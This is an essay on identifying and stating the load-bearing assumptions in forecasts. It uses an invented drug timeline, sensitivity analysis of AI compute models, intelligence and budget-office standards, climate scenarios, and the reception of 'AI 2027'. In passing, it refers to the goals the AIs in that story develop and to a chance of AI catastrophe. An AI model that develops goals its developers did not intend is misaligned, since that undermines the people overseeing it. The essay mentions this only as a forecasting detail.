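A small invented timeline shows how to find the load-bearing assumptions. AI automates research in 2029, the resulting drug candidates enter trials in 2030, regulators approve one in 2037, and half of eligible patients have received it by 2045. The final date is a starting date plus three intervals:

2029 + 1 + 7 + 8 = 2045.

The table shows what happens when a forecaster changes these numbers or one of the conditions behind them.

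| Change | AI automates research | Drug candidates | Approval | Half of patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2029 | 2030 | 2037 | 2045 |
| AI arrives five years late | 2034 | 2035 | 2042 | 2050 |
| Trials and review take 10 years | 2029 | 2030 | 2040 | 2048 |
| The first candidates fail, and others enter trials in 2034 | 2029 | 2030 | 2041 | 2049 |
| Adoption takes twice as long | 2029 | 2030 | 2037 | 2053 |
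| Insurers never cover more than 40 percent of patients | 2029 | 2030 | 2037 | Never |

The delay to AI pushes back all four dates. Slow adoption affects only the last date, but delays it more than the AI delay does, and if insurance is limited, the last milestone is never reached. Someone who cares mainly about patients should therefore watch insurers at least as closely as AI companies.

The comparison also depends on how much each assumption is changed. A five-year delay in AI may be likely, while a doubling of the adoption time may be extreme. It is fairer to change each assumption by an amount the forecaster considers equally likely, for example to the value that has a one in ten chance of being exceeded.

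Two of the rows show assumptions that the original list of dates did not state. The ten years given for trials was the median time in clinical development in 2025, so the original timeline assumes that development will become about 30 percent shorter. It also assumes that at least one of the first candidates works. At current success rates, the chance of that is about 50 percent with ten independent candidates and much lower with two.

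The links between the dates are assumptions too. A delay in AI would push back the later dates only if the drug needs automated research. Companies had AI-designed drugs in trials in 2026, and one of those might reach the same patients by 2037 anyway. That would count if the timeline is about any drug for the disease, but not if it is only about drugs from automated research.

### Changing two together

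If AI is five years late and adoption takes twice as long, half of patients will have been treated by 2058, a total delay of 13 years. Five of those years come from the late AI and eight from the slower adoption, so testing each change separately and adding the delays would have given the same result. Adding them doesn't work when the effect of one change depends on another.

Suppose a drug's approval takes seven years only because regulators have a fast pathway for drugs of its type, and would otherwise take ten. Parliament may close that pathway to drugs that enter trials after 2033.

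| AI automates research | Fast pathway | Half of patients treated | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Stays open | 2045 | None |
| 2029 | Closes after 2033 | 2045 | None |
| 2034 | Stays open | 2050 | 5 years |
| 2034 | Closes after 2033 | 2053 | 8 years |

The law closing the pathway adds three years if AI is late, but has no effect if AI arrives on time, because the candidates then enter trials in 2030. A forecaster who tests one change at a time would test the law only with AI on time, conclude that it doesn't matter, and stop following it.

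Testing assumptions one at a time can also miss the importance of those that back each other up. Suppose half of patients will get the drug if either insurers pay for it or its price falls to a level patients can afford. If only one of these fails, the 2045 date still holds, so each looks unimportant when tested alone. If both fail, the milestone is never reached.

Ten assumptions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, too many to work through by hand. It makes sense to start with pairs that a single event could undermine, since these are the most likely to fail together. A recession, for instance, could slow investment in AI and cut what insurers can spend.

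### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when its inputs change, and a computer can test many combinations of inputs. In a simulation such as the AI Futures Model, one way is to run the model thousands of times with every input varying, then compare the runs in which a given input was high with those in which it was low. If the median date is 2030 in one group and 2045 in the other, that input matters a great deal. If both medians are 2036, the input either matters little or has effects that cancel out across runs.

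Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model shows how a few inputs can dominate a forecast. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, and then when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. She based the first estimate on comparisons with biology, which gave very different figures. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, while all the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed about 10⁴¹. Comparisons with the size of the brain or the genome gave figures in between.

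A much simpler model with round numbers shows the effect of that disagreement. The wait in years is

log₂(computation needed ÷ computation affordable today) ÷ (c + a + b).

Here c, a and b are the doublings per year in affordable computation due to cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, respectively. If the largest affordable training run in 2020 was 10²⁴ operations, the central values in the table give a wait of about 26 years, until 2046.

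| Input | Central value | Range tested | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation needed | 10³⁴ | 10³⁰ to 10³⁸ | 2035 to 2056 |
| Time for budgets to double | 2 years | 1 to 4 years | 2038 to 2052 |
| Time for algorithms to halve the need | 2.5 years | 2 to 3 years | 2044 to 2047 |
| Time for chip prices to halve | 2.5 years | 2 to 3 years | 2044 to 2047 |

The amount of computation needed for training has the largest effect on the forecast because it is so uncertain, even though a hundredfold change in it moves the date by only about five years. More research on chip prices would hardly narrow the forecast, but a good argument that training needs 10³² operations rather than 10³⁶ would move it by a decade. The inputs also interact. If training needs 10³⁸ operations and budgets double only every four years, the date is 2064, more than two years later than adding the two separate delays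 would give.

An input can also seem unimportant because the range tested is too narrow. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the halving time for language models had been about eight months. Using eight months in the simple model moves the date from 2046 to 2034, a 12-year shift that is four times the spread the table shows for algorithms. Progress on language models may not carry over fully to everything a transformative system must do, but the range of two to three years clearly left out values worth testing.

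Sarma and colleagues name the same three inputs as critical to Cotra's model: computing requirements, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress. In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that less demanding training might be enough. This changed her estimate of computing requirements, the input with the largest effect in the table.

Sensitivity analysis can't test what a model leaves out. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend building competing models with different structures, as well as varying the numbers within a single model. They also want critics to build scenarios in which a leading forecast fails. If three models all depend on the assumption that more computation reliably produces more capable AI, their agreement on a date is not three separate pieces of evidence.

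### Assumptions that lists leave out

The assumptions most often missing from a list are those that would apply to almost any forecast: that there is no major war, that no government bans the technology, that investors keep paying, and that the law stays as it is. Forecasters leave them out because each seems safe in any given year. Over a long period they are much less safe together. If each of the four has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, and they fail independently, the chance that all four hold from 2026 to 2045 is

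0.99⁷⁶ ≈ 0.47.

These probabilities are invented, and not every failed assumption would invalidate a timeline. A short recession might delay a milestone by a year, and a ban in one country could leave the rest of the world unaffected. But a forecaster who gives a milestone a 70 percent chance in 2045 should check whether they accounted for these risks or implicitly assumed they wouldn't happen.

Even careful lists of assumptions leave some possibilities out. Dewar and colleagues told their imaginary sleepers that there had been no major nuclear war, which openly excluded that possibility from the start. The nine questions behind the AI scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) also omit some large events, including a global economic crisis, a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, and a public backlash against AI, according to CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. CFG considered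 these events "upstream", meaning that they act mainly by changing things that are on the list.

This is a sensible way to shorten a list, but the events that break several assumptions at once are often upstream. CFG itself says that losing access to Taiwan's chip factories could trigger a global economic crisis, slow the growth of computing power and make an AI arms race between the US and China more likely. In the invented drug timeline, the same event could delay the AI, cut funding for the trials and leave insurers unable to pay.

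A timeline that assumes the law won't change can predict adoption too early or too late. Romania's farmers had to stop growing genetically modified soybeans when the country joined the EU, but the FDA's proposed pathway for personalised gene editing could make some treatments available sooner. A timeline that assumes seven-year approvals may depend on a reform that no legislature has passed.

An easy way to find missing assumptions is to show the list to someone who did not help make it. Dewar suggests presenting it as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites the outsider to add one that seems obvious. He reports that planners have found some of their most critical unstated assumptions this way.

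### Triggers for reassessment

In their 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider their plans for AI. Their two examples are AI completing weeks-long software projects without human help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would call for revising the assumptions behind longer timelines.

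AI has arguably passed the software trigger. In February 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks, mostly unsupervised, and wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. An engineer had designed the tests used to check their code. But METR put the same model's 50 percent time horizon at about 12 hours, well short of the 80 hours in two working weeks. Both results can be right, because a project with excellent tests is easier to automate than most. The trigger doesn't specify whether one success is enough or whether AI must manage typical projects reliably, so two officials could disagree about whether to act.

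The research trigger is harder to judge. METR's October study of Anthropic implied that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI did a share s of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go 1/(1 − s) times as fast, so a factor of 1.7 would mean s was about 41 percent. That is just below the threshold, but the calculation is crude, because AI could be doing well over half of all research tasks while people remain busy with the slowest ones. The evidence doesn't show that AI has crossed this threshold, since there is no agreed way of counting tasks. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to develop standard measures of how much of their research is automated, though they expect competition to make companies reluctant to share them.

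They also warn against treating such thresholds as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. They prefer to track several indicators and use them to structure regular reviews. Those reviews would have to be frequent. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described leading models as well below expert level on some tests of new reasoning, including one in research-level mathematics, but by November AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

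The drug timeline could have signposts of its own.

| Assumption | Signpost that it is failing | Dates to revise |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates research in 2029 | At the end of 2028, scientists still design most experiments at the leading AI companies | All four |
| Trials and review take seven years | No candidate has finished Phase II by the end of 2034 | Approval and treatment |
| Adoption takes eight years | In 2039, insurers cover fewer than a quarter of eligible patients | Treatment |

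The Phase II signpost is based on recent successful drugs, which spent 10.5 years in trials and review, including 5.9 years in Phases I and II. Fitting trials and review into seven years means cutting each stage by a third. A candidate that enters trials at the start of 2030 would then finish Phase II in late 2033. If no candidate has finished Phase II by the end of 2034, approval in 2037 is out of reach, because Phase III and review would take another 3.1 years even at the faster pace.

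## How to state the assumptions

To help readers use a timeline's load-bearing assumptions, a forecaster can print a short label with the timeline. For each assumption, the label gives the probability that it holds, the dates that depend on it, what happens to those dates if it fails, and a signpost of failure. The table shows a label for the invented drug timeline, in which AI automates research in 2029 and half of eligible patients have received a resulting drug by 2045. The probabilities are also invented.

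| Assumption | Probability | Dates that depend on it | If it fails | Signpost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates research in 2029 | 60% | All four | All move five years later | At the end of 2028, scientists still design most experiments at the leading AI companies |
| One of the first drug candidates works | 70% | Approval, treatment | Both move four years later | Companies have dropped all the first candidates by 2033 |
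| Trials and review take seven years, not ten | 50% | Approval, treatment | Both move three years later | No candidate has finished Phase II by the end of 2034 |
| Half of patients get the drug within eight years of approval | 60% | Treatment | It moves eight years later | Four years after approval, fewer than a tenth of patients have had it |
| Insurers cover more than half of patients | 80% | Treatment | It never happens | In 2039, insurers cover fewer than a quarter |

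If the assumptions fail independently, and by exactly these amounts, the chance that all five hold is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.10.

The 32 combinations together give a 31 percent chance that half of patients will have had the drug by 2050, a median date of 2054, and a 20 percent chance that half never will. Each assumption is at least as likely to hold as to fail, so a writer who assumes the more likely outcome at every step can forecast 2045, nine years before the median. This gap exists because every failure in the table causes a delay. Including possible good luck, such as AI arriving early, would narrow the gap.

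The label therefore needs a line at the top explaining what kind of date 2045 is, such as "Projection: we give this date a 10 percent chance, and our median is 2054."

Stating probabilities as numbers matters because words are ambiguous. Readers still can't tell how confident Kahn and Wiener were in their hundred innovations, and a recent prediction by Anthropic has the same problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of the company's statements, such as those using "we expect", suggest a probability above 50 percent, while others sound less confident. If the prediction fails, a forecast of 80 percent would receive a squared-error penalty of 0.64, but a forecast of 30 percent would receive only 0.09.

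### Two standards already in use

American intelligence agencies have had written rules about assumptions since 2007. Their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was badly wrong, and the National Intelligence University counts it among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on how well analysts express uncertainty, which led to Intelligence Community Directive 203.

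The current version of *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets nine standards that every analysis by the U.S. Intelligence Community must meet. One is to separate information from assumptions and judgments. Analysts must state an assumption when their argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They must also explain how their conclusion would change if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would make them change that conclusion.

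In the Iraq case, analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors because he had something to hide. Today's rules would have required them to tell readers how much weaker their conclusion would be if he had another reason, such as wanting Iran to think he was armed.

The directive covers most of what a label should include. It also assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. But that scale applies to conclusions about events, and analysts don't have to give a probability for the assumptions behind those conclusions.

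The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the budget for Congress, instead bases its baseline projections of taxes, spending and debt on the assumption that the relevant laws generally stay the same. CBO (2026) projected that federal debt would reach 120 percent of GDP in 2036. The economic forecast behind this figure reflects trade policy as of November 20, 2025, and other laws and economic developments as of December 3. The budget projections also include laws in place on January 14, 2026. These dates let readers check whether a new tariff or tax cut came too late to be included.

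The baseline departs from "current law" in some places, however. *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (Towner, 2026) explains that most temporary tax cuts end on schedule in the baseline, but food programmes and road spending continue past their legal end dates. A 1985 budget law requires some of these exceptions. In written questions that CBO published in January 2026, Representative Ben Cline asked for a list of every departure from current law and its cost.

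CBO gives no probability that Congress will leave the laws alone. The baseline doesn't need one for its main purpose, which is to give Congress the same starting point for measuring what each bill would cost. Forecasting the actual debt requires considering other cases. CRFB (2026), a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, calculated that debt would reach 131 percent of GDP in 2036 if the courts struck down many of the new tariffs and Congress extended temporary tax cuts and revived expired health insurance subsidies. The total alone doesn't show which of these changes adds the most debt.

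People have mistaken a baseline for a forecast before. In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office projected surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion over the next ten years, assuming that laws would not change. Politicians cited the projected surpluses as a reason to cut taxes, and the tax cuts made that assumption false. The government instead ran deficits totaling about $6 trillion, and new laws account for most of the difference.

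### Conditional dates in 1964

Gordon and Helmer put conditions into their questions. They kept 32 possible weapon systems from their weapons panel's suggestions. For most of these, they asked for one date under the status quo and another under a crash programme. In the last round, panellists also gave an "absolute" date, which took account of how likely they thought a crash programme was.

Each panellist's absolute date, their overall median, should lie between their status-quo and crash-programme dates. If someone's median date for a weapon is 1980 under the status quo and 1974 with a crash programme, their absolute date must fall between 1974 and 1980, whatever chance they give the crash programme. But for a few weapons, the panel's absolute date was later than its status-quo date.

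Gordon and Helmer thought it more likely that the panellists' earlier answers had tacitly assumed "a decision to go ahead with the weapon system" than that the panellists had changed their minds between rounds. Many panellists had apparently taken "status quo" to mean an ordinary development programme, but it can also mean no programme at all.

An assumption like this can move a forecast date by decades. If there is a 40 percent chance that nobody ever decides to build the weapon, the overall probability that it has been built reaches 50 percent only when the probability given a decision to build it reaches about 83 percent, since 0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5. If the chance of no decision is above 50 percent, there is no median date. Gordon and Helmer could see the problem only because they also asked for an unconditional date, which any forecaster could do with little effort.

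Their panel on war shows how easily a summary of conditional answers can mislead. Each panellist estimated the chance of a major war within ten years, then estimated it again assuming that governments vigorously pursued the peace measures that panellist favoured. The panel's median estimate fell by 75 percent, but the median of the individual reductions was only 25 percent. An invented panel of three shows how both can be true.

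| Panellist | Chance of war | Chance with peace measures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | None |
| B | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| C | 40% | 4% | 90% |
| Median of the column | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The median chance falls from 20 to 5 percent, although only one of the three panellists expects the measures to help that much. A forecaster who reports a panel's conditional answers should therefore also report how much the condition changed each panellist's estimate.

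### Conditions in a title

Readers are less likely to miss a condition if it is in the title. *Looking ahead to 2050* (steven0461, 2022), an essay on the forecasting platform Metaculus, has the subtitle "Charting scenarios without transformative AI". Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Anyone who reads the full title will know that the essay isn't an overall forecast for 2050.

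The title gives no probability for its condition that transformative AI won't have arrived by 2050. In 2022, Cotra's median date for its arrival was about 2040, so by her estimate the chance of reaching 2050 without it was below 50 percent. The title also doesn't specify why transformative AI is missing. AI research could have stalled, governments could have banned it, or a war could have destroyed the chip factories. Medicine in 2050 would look very different in each case.

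Climate researchers stated their assumptions clearly, but many readers overlooked them. In 2011 they published four pathways for use in climate models, and RCP8.5 had the highest emissions. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human influences would trap in 2100. Its developers assumed no climate policy, a population of 12 billion, slow technical progress and heavy use of coal, which put RCP8.5 near the top of the range of scenarios without climate policy.

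Scientists, officials and journalists nevertheless came to call the RCP8.5 pathway "business as usual". The confusion is understandable, since RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, which people could easily take to mean that the world carried on as before. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that RCP8.5 would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. They thought warming under existing policies would be about 3°C, rather than the 5°C often associated with RCP8.5.

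Other researchers replied that RCP8.5 had closely matched total emissions since 2005 and was still useful for studying the period up to 2050. This doesn't refute the objection, because emissions pathways, like adoption curves with different ceilings, can be almost identical for 15 years and far apart after 80.

The name "RCP8.5" describes the pathway's result but not its assumptions. "No climate policy, five times as much coal" would have been a clumsier name, but readers who expected coal use to fall would have known that the pathway was based on a different assumption.

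### What "AI 2027" meant by 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the story in *AI 2027* their "best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like, and wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy.

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when he and his co-authors began drafting AI 2027 in early 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. AI 2027 kept its original timeline and mentioned the difference in a footnote. Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the single most likely year, and he later explained that they had considered moving the story back a year but decided it would take a lot of extra time without changing the implications.

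Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, was more explicit. His announcement of the project on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20 percent chance that events would move at least that fast. That description is much more informative than "best guess", but it appeared on his blog, not in the story's title.

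The story's details were less certain than its main events. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the authors tried to choose the most likely course for the big questions, such as timing and government involvement, but then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. He recalled giving a probability of only 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the AIs in the story develop. Such details need their own probabilities, because a single label for the whole story would hide these differences in certainty.

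Millions of people read the story, and many took the year as a firm prediction. When the group published a new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that its authors had postponed the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists errors in these reports. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Others compared the year previously judged most likely with a new median, or attributed results based on Lifland's estimates to Kokotajlo.

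Comparing a most likely year with a median exaggerates the change in a forecast. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a change of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from 2027, which was his most likely year, makes the change look like three and a half years.

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* includes the caveats that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. But the headline still describes a delay, and the sentence with the caveats doesn't mention that Lifland's median was four years later than 2027. The authors accepted part of the blame because they had not reported their old medians or new most likely year very prominently. In November 2025, seven months after publication, they added a note near the top of the story's web page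 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

### The dispute over the timeline model

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the calculations published with the story. titotal, a computational physicist, concentrated on the forecast of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do a human AI researcher's coding work much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability, which doubled in 4.5 months. With a probability of roughly 40 percent, each later doubling would then take 10 percent less time than the one before.

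If doublings keep getting faster in this way, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The model's horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. titotal points out that this would be true even of an AI that could manage only tasks lasting a nanosecond. The model used a fixed value of 10 percent for one of the numbers that most affected the result, with no allowance for uncertainty.

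The next table shows how much depends on it. The table uses Lifland's requirement that a superhuman coder have a horizon of ten working years, which is about 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. It leaves out any help that AI gives to research.

| Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Time to a ten-year horizon | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 months | Never |
| 5% | 51 months | 90 months |
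| 10% | 37 months | 45 months |
| 20% | 22 months | 22.5 months |

titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the existing data if one accepts plausible reasons for ignoring some of it. They gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them, and objected to people making life decisions on the basis of a "shoddy" model presented as rigorous research.

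Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed to correct a misleading graph and drop one of their arguments, and a newer version of the model allowed for uncertainty about the 10 percent. But they still thought doublings could get easier, arguing that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years probably requires fewer new skills than going from one day to ten. They also thought a forecast has to include important factors even where there are no data, and they said the revised model still gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

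Both sides accept that judgment determined much of the result. Kokotajlo later explained that the group wrote the story and the supporting research in parallel, and used the timeline model largely to check that 2027 was plausible. Readers could easily have assumed that the model produced the date. A line such as "The 10 percent is our guess; at 5 percent the date is 14 months later" would have corrected that impression without anyone having to read the code.

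Events since then have been closer to the story than many critics expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that reality has moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as "AI 2027" predicted. The story puts the superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70 to 90 percent of that speed, it would arrive between about May 2027 and early 2028. An arrival in that range wouldn't show that the 10 percent was well chosen, because some of titotal's other curves give similar dates from different assumptions.

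### Is "AI 2040: Plan A" a forecast?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, its plan for a US–Chinese agreement. *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. Someone who saw only this title and that of the group's earlier *AI 2027* might think the group had postponed its forecast by 13 years.

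This time the press understood the explanation better. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the scenario as a "prescription" for slowing AI down. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander also told readers that the scenario wasn't another prediction. In a footnote to "AI 2027", quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the group had already denied mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy.

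The plan still depends on forecasts of what would follow the agreement, including that the economy would double every year and that the share of Americans with paid work would fall to 8 percent by 2036–37. Critics can dispute these forecasts even though the authors don't predict that the agreement will happen.

The authors have put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15 percent chance of catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply about a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. The plan may still be a good recommendation, since the alternatives may be worse. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers can accept the same forecasts and still choose differently because their values, constraints and tolerance of risk differ.

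One reader admired the plan's detail but wanted a list of its political assumptions. By 2028, for example, American leaders would have to see AI development as a race with China towards superintelligence. The reader also asked why the government would leave such dangerous technology to private companies. The overall probability of 5 to 20 percent may allow for both problems, but without separate estimates nobody can tell which the authors consider more serious.

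### Whether readers use the label

The reception of "AI 2027" suggests many readers ignore caveats, and experiments show that some misunderstand them. In studies published in 2003, the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people to judge the probability that statements of the form "if A, then B" were true. About half gave the probability of B given A, as a forecaster would intend. A large minority gave the probability that A and B were both true.

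A reader who made that mistake with the invented gene therapy forecast of a 70 percent chance if the price falls would be far too optimistic, because the chance of both events was only 21 percent (0.30 × 0.70). One remedy is to print the overall probability next to the conditional one. These experiments used simple statements, such as ones about cards, so they don't show how often people misread a long scenario.

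Where the caveat appears also matters. In a British trial published in 2019, researchers edited press releases about health studies, in some cases adding a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. About 20 percent of news stories included such a statement when the press release did, and almost none when it did not. The difference was smaller when the researchers compared the groups as originally randomised, because press offices did not always keep the edits. Adding the caveats did not noticeably reduce coverage. So a caveat in the announcement does not reach most readers, but one that appears only in a footnote probably reaches even fewer.

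Forecasters may also worry that a prominent caveat will make people dismiss their work, which is why Lifland hesitated to add a disclaimer about the model's intuitive estimates. But in experiments published in 2020, including one on the BBC News website, a numerical range around a figure reduced readers' trust only slightly, and less than vague verbal warnings did. Most of the figures concerned present facts, such as unemployment, so the effect on a forecast of superintelligence could be larger.

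Another objection is that caveats protect forecasters from ever being wrong. Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had failed often argued that the predictions' conditions had not been met. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts are open to this objection because they are conditional on AI development "going as fast as is technically feasible". If a milestone arrives late, the forecasters could say that companies had been too cautious, and nobody could check this because nobody can observe how fast development could have gone.

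A conditional forecast is easier to check if its conditions are observable and the forecaster gives a probability for them. One such condition is "No government limits the size of training runs for more than three months before 2029." If the forecaster gives this an 80 percent chance and a government imposes such a limit, the date that depended on the condition remains untested, but the 80 percent still counts against the forecaster. If the forecaster also publishes an unconditional date, that date can be scored whether or not the condition holds.

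Long lists create the opposite problem, because a reader may miss the assumption that matters most. In experiments on American drug advertisements published in 2017, people who heard a drug's serious side effects together with minor ones judged the side effects less severe overall than people who heard only the serious ones. A list that gives equal space to a ban on AI and a shortage of laboratory equipment could likewise make readers less concerned about the ban.

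Forecasters can reduce this risk by putting the most important assumptions first and moving minor ones to an appendix. In the drug label, the pace of adoption should come first if readers care mainly about the median date. If it were certain that half of patients would get the drug within eight years of approval, the median would move from 2054 to 2050. Making any one of the other four assumptions certain would bring the median forward by only a year. For readers who want to know whether the milestone will happen at all, insurance should come first, since it accounts for the entire 20 percent chance of "never".
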